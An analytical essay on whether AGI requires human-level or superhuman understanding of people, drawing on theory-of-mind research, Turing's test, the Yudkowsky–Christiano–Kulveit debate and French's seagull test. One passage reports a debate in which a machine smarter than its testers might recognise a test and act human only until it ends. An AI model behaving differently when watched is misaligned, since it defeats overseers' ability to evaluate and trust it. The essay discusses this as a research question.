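# Where to set the bar for artificial general intelligence: human-level performance or superhuman understanding of people

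## General intelligence, theory of mind and human-like reactions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle a very wide range of cognitive tasks, whereas most earlier AI systems could do only one, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Researchers disagree about how well an AGI must handle these tasks and whom to compare it with, and Cuzzolin (2026) notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that AGI still lacks a proper formal definition. Much of what humans do is understand and respond to other humans, so part of the disagreement is about whether an AGI must also react as a human would, and how much ability that would take. The answer matters most for entry-level AGI, the weakest system that would still count as generally intelligent, because a requirement that only very able machines can meet would exclude it by definition.

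At lunch in an accounting firm, Tom jokes about people who cannot keep a marriage together. He does not know that Ruth, sitting across the table, finalised her divorce last week. She gives a short laugh, looks at her plate and goes back to her desk early.

Several things in this scene are easy to confuse. The first is the ability to do a task as well as a person. Tom keeps accounts as well as Ruth does, and a machine might too. The second is the ability to predict how a person will react, which Tom has just failed to do. The third is the ability to react that way oneself. An actress playing Ruth has it, and so would a machine that typed the equivalent of the short laugh when someone made the joke at its expense. Ruth's hurt and a taste in jokes are not abilities. A person can have both without being able to predict anyone's reactions, and the actress can perform the laugh perfectly when she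 is in a very good mood.

### Theory of mind

Tom has a theory of mind, but he used it poorly at lunch. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Cuzzolin reports that at least one author, Schneider, treats it as a core component of AGI. The term comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who called such a system of inferences a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because the inferences serve to predict what others will do. They set aside whether the chimpanzee's theory was accurate or complete, so having a theory of mind does not by itself imply having a good one.

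Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, thirty-second films of a human actor struggling to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, but she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. She might also have picked what she would do in the actor's place, which Premack and Woodruff called empathy. To test this, they filmed the same problems with two different actors, her favourite trainer and an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection, and paired each solution with a photograph of a failure or an accident. In the first round she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the trainer and twice out of eight for the acquaintance. If Sarah had simply been imagining herself in the film, her choices would not have depended on the actor. But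 as Premack and Woodruff acknowledged, she may have been choosing what she would have liked to see happen rather than predicting what would happen. Twenty years later Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that this line of work with apes and monkeys had made no substantial progress.

Experiments with children ran into a related difficulty, and psychologists found a neat way round it. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, recount the reasoning. One can often predict what somebody will do by looking at the world and ignoring the mind: if the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person comes in, she will probably look in the basket. Only when she believes something false do the two methods give different answers. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a task on this idea in 1983, and Baron-Cohen (1985), with Alan Leslie and Uta Frith,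 simplified it into the version that has become standard. It goes like this:

1. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look.

Children say the basket if they answer from Sally's belief and the box if they answer from the actual state of the world. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket. Summarising the replications, Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) report that children younger than four to five typically fail.

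Bloom and German nevertheless wanted psychologists to stop using the task as a test of theory of mind, because passing it takes other skills as well. The child has to follow two characters through a story, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail when the question is about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no belief. And children show some grasp of other minds well before they pass. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had not seen where it went. Bloom and German did think a pass is informative, more so than a failure. But a child who passes has kept track of a single mistaken belief about a piece of chocolate, while Ruth, at lunch, had to work out that Tom was mistaken about her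 marriage, infer that he meant no harm, and weigh her own hurt against the awkwardness of telling him.

Someone else at the table could have known exactly how Ruth felt without sharing the feeling. Wikipedia's *Theory of mind* describes empathy as emotional perspective-taking and theory of mind as cognitive perspective-taking. In humans the two may be hard to separate, depending on how people predict one another. Cuzzolin sets out the main accounts. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, form hypotheses and check them against experience. According to simulation theory, people run their own reasoning with the other person's beliefs and desires in place of their own, and ask what they would do. This works only to the extent that minds are alike. If simulation theory is right, much of Ruth's colleagues' understanding of her comes from being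 able to feel humiliated themselves, and a machine that cannot would have to understand her in some other way. If theory-theory is closer to the truth, humans have less of an advantage. Cuzzolin notes that several authors want to move beyond this dichotomy, so how large the advantage is remains unsettled.

### Three readings of "react as a human would"

The phrase "react as a human would" is ambiguous, and a good deal hangs on which of the following standards someone has in mind.

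- Generic imitation is reacting as some plausible human would.
- Population imitation is producing the same spread of reactions as a whole group of people.
- Person-specific imitation is reacting as one particular person would.

Suppose Tom's joke is aimed at a new employee at the table. He may laugh, wince or ask for the salt. Because he is human, whatever he does is a plausible human reaction. A person can therefore imitate a generic human without effort and without modelling anyone.

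Premack and Woodruff remarked in a footnote that to behave as a three-year-old would, one has to know what a three-year-old knows, which seems equivalent to making inferences about another's knowledge. An adult human doesn't need such inferences to react like an adult human, but a machine with a very different mind may, unless it has encountered so many human reactions that it can simply continue a familiar pattern. Premack and Woodruff had to consider this rival explanation for the behavior of the chimpanzee Sarah.

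Population imitation already requires more than the new employee can do by being himself. If the staff heard the joke, most would laugh politely, some would say nothing and a few would object. A successful imitator who heard it a hundred times would react in each of these ways about as often as the staff do. The new employee would mostly repeat his own reaction, and would have to know the staff to do better.

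He probably could not react as Ruth would if he had met her only that morning, because hardly anyone can do this for a stranger. The psychologist William Ickes has people guess what another person was thinking or feeling at a given moment, then scores the guesses against that person's own report. In an interview with Meet Innovators (2011), Ickes said that two strangers score about 20 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a baseline of about 5. These are round figures from a conversation, and they concern reading a person's thoughts, which is not quite the same as predicting what she will do. They still suggest that people can tell little of what a stranger is thinking or feeling.

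Friends and relatives know more about a person than strangers do, but not always enough to predict that person's tastes better than a fairly simple program. *Making sense of recommendations*, by Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, compared people with recommender systems, software that suggests films or products, at predicting which jokes a given person would find funny. The software was more accurate than strangers, friends and family. Valley News (2016) reported that people predicted their partners' ratings rather well, but that the software did much better using a person's ratings of four jokes and a statistical model of how 454 people had rated the same set. The software did this one narrow kind of person-specific prediction without attributing beliefs or feelings to anyone, so its success is not evidence of theory of mind, let alone general intelligence. It also predicted only a number on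 a rating scale and did not react to the jokes as a person might, for example by laughing.

### Turing's version of the dispute

People have questioned whether it is fair to require machines to be human-like since Turing (1950) proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge converses in text and tries to tell a machine from a human. Turing expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after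 five minutes of questioning. He was therefore forecasting a machine that would mislead the judge about three times in ten, compared with five in ten if the judge were guessing. Researchers have since run tests of this kind on modern language models.

The interrogator has never met the players and has no particular person to compare them with, so generic imitation is enough to win. Turing saw that this was a weaker demand than exact prediction, and he illustrated the difference with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly variable answers. He wrote that a digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, the computer might choose at random among five values.

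| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Suppose the analyser's answers in this example have the same spread as the computer's. The computer then reproduces the spread perfectly, which is what population imitation requires. Yet the chance that the two machines agree on any one occasion is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.19² + 0.06², or about 37 per cent. A computer that always answered 3.14 would agree with the analyser more often, 55 per cent of the time, but it would soon be easy to tell apart, because an analyser would hardly ever say 3.14 twelve times running. An imitator can therefore get better at matching single answers by getting worse at matching the spread, and vice versa.

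Exact imitation of an individual depends heavily on what the imitator knows. Turing pointed out that a computer with enough speed and storage can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, provided it has the full table of that machine's behaviour. Without the table, imitation can be much harder. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. People's behaviour reveals their habits in a way that the program's replies did not, but the example shows that observing someone, for however long, does not guarantee the ability to reproduce their behaviour.

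Turing also raised the main objection to his own game, which is that it puts the machine at an unfair disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, yet nobody would conclude that he cannot think. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing considered this objection very strong, but he answered that if a machine can play the game satisfactorily anyway, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

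That answer is useful only for deciding whether machines could ever think, because it treats a win as sufficient evidence of intelligence and a loss as showing very little. Setting the minimum for AGI requires knowing which abilities a machine must have. The answer does not weaken the objection there, since a machine might be generally intelligent and still lose every game.

Imitating a person at a task can even take more ability than doing the task well. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, and replied that the machine would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator. His own specimen dialogue may contain one. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and 105621 is the answer someone would get by forgetting to carry a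 one into the hundreds column. A machine that did this on purpose would need to be able to add and to know how long people take over a sum and which mistakes they tend to make.

Turing was more relaxed about feelings. He quoted the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a mechanism could artificially signal pleasure or grief but not feel them. Turing replied that by this standard one could never be sure that other people think either. He thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but he allowed that its inability to do so would add to the difficulty of friendliness between people and machines, which suggests that a missing taste may affect behaviour.

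People today disagree about AGI along the same lines, and there are three main positions. The first is that a machine able to react as a human would, without being human, would need strongly superhuman theory of mind. On this view, it would have to predict people's reactions far better than the best human judges of people can, so it would already be far beyond entry-level AGI. The second is that a first general intelligence need not model human tastes, emotions or goals. The third is that AGI needs only the social understanding of an ordinary person. At Tom's lunch, that would mean seeing that Ruth is upset, and why, without having to be able to stand in for her.

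## The case that reacting as a human would takes superhuman ability

No single author has made the whole case that a machine must understand people far better than people do in order to react as a human would. Its parts come from arguments about other questions, such as how language models learn or when a computer will pass the Turing test. The most detailed part is an argument about prediction.

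### Predicting a person and being one

GPTs, the language models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, are first trained to predict text. Given a passage that somebody wrote, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 100 per cent, about 2.3 when it is 20 per cent, and about 20 when it is one in a million. The program repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

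Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict human text can become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. His first example is a list, probably somewhere on the Internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The author of the line only has to multiply, but predicting the rest of the line from 8633 requires factorising that number, and for primes with hundreds of digits nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

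Hash functions have the same asymmetry. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. Computing the string from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the phrase that produced it. Anyone can write a convincing new line by picking a phrase, computing its hash and putting the hash first, but predicting the phrase in someone else's line requires recovering it from the hash. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one.

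A LessWrong participant discussing *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* worked out how this training would affect a GPT's own attempts to write such lines. If the model chose a phrase and confidently predicted its hash, it would nearly always be penalized heavily, because the author of the page had a different phrase in mind. It does better by giving each of the 64 possible characters a probability of 1/64. When the trained model has to write a line of its own, it therefore produces a random string followed by an unrelated phrase, and anyone who can compute the function can tell that the two don't match. A model can therefore train on the harder task of predicting these lines and still do badly at the easier task of writing them.

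Yudkowsky then considered a mind that predicts what a person will say. If somebody asks you to make up random words and you say four, the last of which is "mongo", this takes no skill, because anything you say is a human answer. Another mind might hear the first three words, perhaps read everything you have ever posted on social media, and give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Yudkowsky did not claim that GPTs were anywhere near this. He argued that such a mind could play you extremely well on stage, and that nobody should infer from the performance that it was only as intelligent as you.

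The same goes for mistakes. An actress who knew Tom well enough to predict the errors he would make in this month's accounts could make them herself while playing him. Her accounts would contain as many errors as his, even though she would be less error-prone. Turing's machine, which gave wrong answers on purpose, could make any mistake a person might plausibly make, but the actress has to make the ones Tom would make.

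A predictor also has less time than many writers. People spend hours or days on some of the text that GPT-4 had to predict in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky guessed might amount to 200 steps. And some text reports facts that its author did not invent, so predicting the results section of a scientific paper well means predicting the outcome of the experiment. Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

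Ruth gave her short laugh at Tom's lunch without predicting anything. A machine in her place would have to predict the laugh from the outside, which nobody at the table could have done. If reacting as a human would means reacting as Ruth would nearly every time, the machine needs to understand her much better than her closest friends do.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky within a day. Both agreed that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human intelligence, but they disputed that the ability of whoever attempts a task can be inferred from the task's difficulty.

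Christiano illustrated this with a variant of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But you can win a third of the time by ignoring the message and choosing at random, so winning that often is not impressive, however difficult perfect play is. Predicting text is similar because there is always room to do better, and GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit. Christiano thought matching GPT-4's score at predicting text was probably much easier than matching humans at their own tasks.

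In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit argued that the human task is, in the limit, as hard as the GPT's. Part of what a human brain does is predict its own sensory input, such as the activity of light receptors in the eye, and doing this perfectly would require understanding everything that could affect what one sees. Doing it well enough to live as a typical human is much easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but that compares a modest standard with an extreme one. With realistic standards for both, neither task is clearly harder. People would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 would have failed at the tasks of an ordinary human life. Kulveit added that his phone can store a 50,000-digit number, which no human can remember, and that this is very little evidence of which is more capable.

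Another comment in the thread made the point by offering the reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Neither the difficulty of the task nor the size of the reward makes the reader any cleverer.

Kulveit also objected to the examples of the actress and the made-up word. With some simplification, he divided a person's errors into systematic and random ones. Tom may regularly enter refunds in the wrong column, and the simplest way to predict this may be to work through the accounts as he does. He may also mistype a figure because a door slams. Predicting that error is more like predicting lottery numbers, which people can try to do without being able to. A mind with limited resources would not spend much effort predicting "mongo". Kulveit considered a mind that could give the word a 20 per cent probability to be far beyond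 superintelligence, something for philosophical experiments.

This reply seems right to me as far as the made-up word goes, though

 it does less against the example of the actress. Tom's habits are predictable, and a machine that knew them better than his colleagues do would have an ability that no human has. What the example of "mongo" gets wrong is the standard. If Ruth made up four words at breakfast and four more at lunch, they would probably be different words, so an imitator of Ruth does not need to match them either.

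In reply to Kulveit, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He said he had been answering people who think that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more intelligent than the text. To answer them, it is enough to show that an actual human could not solve the GPT's task just by being human. He agreed that text prediction is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he had not meant to claim it was. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered this a retreat from the original wording, while other commenters thought it had always been the natural reading. The reviewer also called the question "academic in 2024", because developers had added synthetic data, feedback from human raters and other things to training on human text.

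Yudkowsky is right that it would take superhuman ability to predict a particular person better than any human judge can, but the first position must also show that a machine would have to do this to react as a human would. If generic imitation is enough, Yudkowsky's own principle counts against that position, since he held that generating something realistic is easier than predicting something in particular. Christiano was less sure. He thought that continuing a given text in a way that looks human could be even harder than predicting the next token, if a second network is used to tell the continuations from real ones. If he is right, the difficulty of generic imitation depends on what is checking it.

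### Using one's own mind as a model

A human predicting how another human will react can use a mind of the same kind, an advantage that Yudkowsky's outside mind lacks. The philosophers Robert Gordon (1986) and Alvin Goldman (1989) built simulation theory on this. To predict what someone will do, you need to know what she believes and wants, but not how beliefs and desires produce decisions, because your own mind does that part.

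Goldman drew on an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Tees learns that his was late and left five minutes ago. When asked who was more upset, 96 per cent of people chose Tees. Goldman found it implausible that they had all learned a psychological law about near misses. More likely, they imagined being each man and noticed which was worse.

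A machine that has never missed a flight, or minded missing one, cannot use its own experience to predict how a person would react. It has to learn that narrowly missing a flight upsets people more than missing it by a wide margin, along with a vast number of similar facts that people never had to learn. Humans do poorly in the machine's position. They share little of an octopus's mind, and no human could pass for an octopus among octopuses. If a machine with an equally foreign mind could pass for a human among humans, it would be doing something people cannot do, which suggests that its general ability to model other minds is well above theirs.

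However, learning something the harder way does not always make the learner better at it. An adult who learns Hungarian well enough to pass for a native has done something that most Hungarians never had to do, but speaks it only about as well as they do. A machine might likewise need years of inference to understand near misses and then understand them about as well as an ordinary traveller. For the argument to work, the skill the machine used to learn this must also be general, so that it would work equally well on other minds. A system that had learned human reactions from a very large number of examples might have no such skill. The software that predicted which jokes people would find funny, for example, had no general grasp of minds.

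People's own minds are also less reliable as models of others than the airport example suggests. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When she later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted almost $9 on average, compared with about $2 for the others. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out in 1992 that most people who hear about the experiment do not expect this result. If they were running their own minds on the workers' situation, they should have got it right, since they would presumably have behaved the same way. Defenders of simulation reply that people imagine the situation badly, and that even a good model gives wrong outputs when its inputs are wrong. Either way, a computer that had read Langer's paper would predict the workers' behavior better than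 a person who consulted his own feelings.

A language model also may not have to reason about humans from the outside. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people's words, or does that thinking by predicting them. He proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a human would write when thinking through the same question step by step, and comparing the answers. If the second request gets better answers, then part of the model's ability comes from having copied the steps that humans take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since the model also has intuitions about news stories that humans lack.

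Yudkowsky doubted that predicting people mostly means becoming like them. Someone can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without being like a handaxe. Christiano agreed that GPTs probably do not work by first deciding whom to simulate and then simulating that person, but he thought that a lot of their ability could still come from copying human thought. Kulveit expected a mixture of methods, some that the model discovered because they helped it to predict people and others that it picked up from the text. To the extent that a model has copied human ways of thinking, it has some of what humans have without effort, and the comparison with the octopus is weaker. A machine that had never encountered human text or behaviour would get no such help.

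### When one ability arrives last

Another argument for the first position rests on how uneven AI abilities are, rather than on how hard it is to understand people. AI systems are often far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, as Kulveit's comparison of people with GPT-4 illustrates. If a machine counts as an AGI only once it matches people at everything, its weakest ability determines when it qualifies, and by then its other abilities may be far above human level.

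Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 100 is the median adult's level and every ability grows by 20 per cent a year.

| Ability | Now | After 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 400 | 667 |
| Programming | 250 | 417 |
| Writing reports | 150 | 250 |
| Planning a long project | 90 | 150 |
| Reacting as a human would | 60 | 100 |

The last ability reaches 100 when 60 × 1.2^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln(100/60) / ln 1.2, or about 2.8 years. By then every ability has grown by the same factor of 100/60, so recall of facts is at about 667. When the machine can finally react as a human would, it is two and a half times as good as the median adult at writing reports and more than four times as good at programming.

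This result depends entirely on which ability is in the bottom row. Suppose we swap "writing reports" and "reacting as a human would". The machine can then already react as a human would, at 150, while it is still worse than the median adult at planning and writing reports. It would be odd to call this machine far above entry-level AGI when, on the strict definition, it is not yet an AGI.

Even with human-like reaction in the bottom row, the example supports only half of the first position. The machine is far above the median adult at most things, but its ability to react as a human would is exactly 100. Nothing in the table implies strongly superhuman theory of mind. Listing theory of mind separately, in a higher row, would imply it, but then we would have to explain why a machine that understands people so well still reacts so badly.

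The size of the lead also depends on assuming that every ability grows at the same rate. If developers concentrated on the weakest ability and it grew by 50 per cent a year, it would reach 100 in about 15 months, when recall of facts would be near 500. If it grew by only 5 per cent a year, it would take ten and a half years, and recall of facts would be near 2,700. A score of 2,700 is also hard to interpret, because there is no obvious sense in which someone can be 27 times as good as the median adult at recalling facts, let alone at reacting to a joke.

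Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, has long held that machines will surpass people in roughly this way. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He expected computers to become powerful enough, and brain research detailed enough, for engineers to reproduce the methods of human intelligence. A machine with those methods would also keep the existing advantages of computers, such as speed, accurate memory and the ability to copy what one machine has learned to another, so it would soon surpass people.

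Kapor answered that human intelligence depends on a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience. Kurzweil's machine would get much of its knowledge by reading, but Kapor thought that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and unwritten. He thought a judge who asked about such things would eventually expose the machine.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil was defending the first position, but together their arguments provide most of the support it needs. Kapor gives a reason to think that human-like reaction will be among the last abilities to arrive, and Kurzweil gives a reason to think that machines' other abilities will be far ahead by then. Combining the two arguments means accepting Kapor's view of the difficulty but rejecting his doubt that machines will get there by 2029. This is consistent, but it makes the first position a forecast about the order in which machines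 will gain abilities. The forecast is wrong if machines learn to hold a convincing conversation before they can plan a long project.

The bet is open until 2029. Its rules are much stricter than the five minutes of questioning Turing had in mind, so a chatbot that fools many judges in a brief test doesn't settle it. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem.

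### Copies and actors

The first position includes the word "must", so a single possible exception refutes it as a claim about every machine. An emulation, which is a working copy of a human brain's processes in a computer, appears to be one. Suppose engineers made a faithful emulation of Ruth, ran it at the speed of her own brain and gave it the sights and sounds of the lunch. It would hear Tom's joke and give a short laugh, or the equivalent. It would do this without predicting Ruth, just as Ruth does it without predicting herself. Its theory of mind and its accounting skills would be as good as hers.

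Nobody can build an emulation of a person today, and perhaps nobody ever will. That matters for forecasts, but not for whether reacting as a human would *requires* superhuman ability. The emulation also would not need to foresee a slip of the finger or a made-up word. A faithful copy of Ruth only needs to have the same probability of each reaction as she does. If small chance events in the brain affect which word comes out, she and the copy will sometimes say different things, just as Ruth would if she could live through the same lunch twice.

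A defender of the first position can answer that the emulation is not a fair example. The claim was about machines that react as a human would *without being human*, and a copy of Ruth's brain is arguably human in every way that matters here. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to machines that produce human reactions by some non-human process, and somebody has to say how different the process must be. A language model that has copied some human habits of thought and worked out the rest falls between an emulation and a fully non-human process. The more it has copied, the less it has to infer, and the weaker the reason to think it needs superhuman ability.

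It can be very hard to tell a machine that would always behave like a human from one that is only pretending. Users of LessWrong ran into this problem when debating whether an AI that passes the Turing test would be safe. One side said a machine passes only if it would behave as a particular human would in all circumstances, with the same probability of each action, whether or not anyone was watching. The other side objected that a test takes place before the machine's behaviour matters. A bank can test applicants for honesty, but gifted con artists will behave honestly until they are left alone with the money. A machine more intelligent than its testers might likewise recognise the test and act human until it was over.

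The strict definition describes what a true copy is, and it excludes a system that drops the act when nobody is looking, but the objection is about what testers can find out from the limited number of situations they can observe. At Tom's lunch, an emulation of Ruth and a far more intelligent machine playing Ruth might give the same laugh. Only the machine would need strongly superhuman theory of mind to keep up the performance among people who had known her for years. So a successful performance alone doesn't show how capable the performer is.

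One participant suggested a way to build an imitator that would be partly consistent with the first position. Developers would start with an AI system somewhat more capable than humans, have it produce large amounts of carefully controlled training data, and use the data to train a smaller model that behaves like a particular person. The imitator would be about as capable as that person, but developers would have needed a superhuman system to make it. The participant thought this would be fairly easy once such a system existed. Others replied that a machine could in principle imitate a given human, but that nobody is close to knowing how to build one.

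## The case that a first general intelligence need not understand human tastes, emotions or goals

Natural selection gave humans specialised abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. Some writers on AI safety argue that a machine could lack all of these and still be generally intelligent.

General intelligence, in this argument, is the ability to learn a very wide variety of things without an instinct for each. Bees don't have to learn how to build hives, nor beavers how to build dams. Humans have neither instinct, but someone who has seen both can imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Humans have far more of this ability than chimpanzees or any other known species, but something could have general intelligence without performing about as well as a human. Evolution produced humans without a plan, by adding to earlier primates, so every human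 has both a general ability to learn and a primate's equipment for handling rivals. An engineer could leave out that equipment. The resulting mind might be weaker than a human brain and still learn a great many things, and it would not be like any human, disabled or otherwise.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1976 that primates became clever largely because they had to deal with each other. If he is right, general intelligence in humans may have grown out of the social understanding that an engineer might want to leave out of a machine. This would explain how humans came to have both, but it would not show that every mind needs both. Similarly, birds fly with feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, but aeroplanes fly without them.

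A machine could also lack an instinct for understanding people and still be able to learn about them. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is in an objective sense the easier of the two. A machine without social instincts would have to learn about people the way people learn calculus. If it met thousands of them and never got better at predicting what they do, that would be a reason to doubt that its intelligence was general, since people are a subject like any other. This one gap might not disqualify it, because humans have gaps too. But the argument is stronger for a machine that has had little contact with people than for one that has had every chance to learn about them and failed.

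Yudkowsky made a broader argument from the number of possible minds. All humans share one brain design, so in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) he drew them as a tiny dot on a map of every mind that could exist. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so "every general intelligence understands human emotions" is very probably false. But a claim that at least one of these minds has some property has as many chances to be true, so it is nearly certain that some possible general intelligence loves human jokes. The argument is little help in predicting which of these minds engineers will build first, especially if they start from human text.

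### A measure with no people in it

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that was meant to apply to any machine or animal. They imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

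- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some fixed reference computer.
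- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.9 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits and 0.5 in another with a complexity of 20 bits. The first environment adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. The second adds 0.5/1,048,576, or about 0.0000005. Nobody can calculate the full score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but the definition is precise. It does not mention people, and an agent that has never encountered a person can score very well.

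One objection is that E includes environments with people in them. If a shopkeeper hands out the reward, understanding shopkeepers helps an agent earn it. How much this matters depends on the weight given to such environments.

If a program described the people directly and the description took a million bits, the environment's weight would be a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point. A much shorter program could state the laws of physics and a starting condition and let people evolve, but it would also have to specify where in the universe to put the agent. Picking one star out of 10²² takes about 73 bits, and picking one companion out of the 8 billion people on its planet takes another 33. Adding up the environments for all 8 billion companions cancels the 33 bits, leaving the 73 plus the bits needed to state the laws of physics. On these rough assumptions, all the environments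 with people on that planet have a combined weight of less than one in 10²². Because no reward exceeds 1, an agent that fails completely with people loses no more than that from its score.

This answer to the objection proves too much, because the formula also gives almost no weight to accountancy, medicine and software engineering, which take place on the same planet. An agent could come close to the highest possible score without being able to do anything that people would pay for. The formula gives little weight to understanding people because it gives more weight to simple environments than to complicated ones, not because Legg and Hutter found that social understanding is unimportant. Some simple environments do reward predicting an opponent, but the opponent is a short program without feelings that follows a pattern in a guessing game.

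The weights also depend on the reference computer. Someone could design one on which the one-bit program "1" generates Tom's office and its staff. The office would then have a weight of one half, and getting on with accountants would matter more than everything else combined. Requiring the reference computer to be simple would exclude this one, but there are several reasonable ways to measure a computer's simplicity. The formula shows that someone can define general intelligence precisely without referring to humans, but not that understanding humans matters little. That conclusion depends on which environments count most, and whoever applies the formula has to choose them.

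### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French imagined an island in the far north where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft, because balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They settle on a test in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks a machine. The machine passes if the philosophers can never tell which is which, but they agree that failing would not prove it cannot fly.

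The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps seagulls from other islands. French concluded that it tests for flight as a Nordic seagull practises it, and that the Turing test likewise tests for intelligence as humans practise it. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he denied that anything could pass without having experienced the world as humans do.

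To show this, he lets the interrogator prepare the day before the test. She asks a sample of people from the human player's culture a list of questions and records their average answers. During the test she asks both players the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the averages.

Her first questions measure reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog", because they have so often encountered bread and butter together. French called such questions subcognitive because they reveal unconscious associations. A critic might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence and should not be allowed in the test, so she turns to questions that seem more legitimate. She asks how plausible, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as the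 name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. These words are in no dictionary, so people judge them by what they sound like. "Flugly" suggests "ugly" but also "snugly" and "cuddly", which suits the bear but not the film star.

Ordinary words work as well as invented ones. French's interrogator can ask for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places, banana splits as medicine or purses as weapons. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anybody who played in them as a child sees the connection. French suggested a rating of about 4 for dry leaves. The interrogator can also ask how funny a joke is. The shape of the body also affects people's associations. A person with eyes on her knees would have quite different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors. Enough questions would expose her, although the position of her eyes has nothing to do with how intelligent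 she is.

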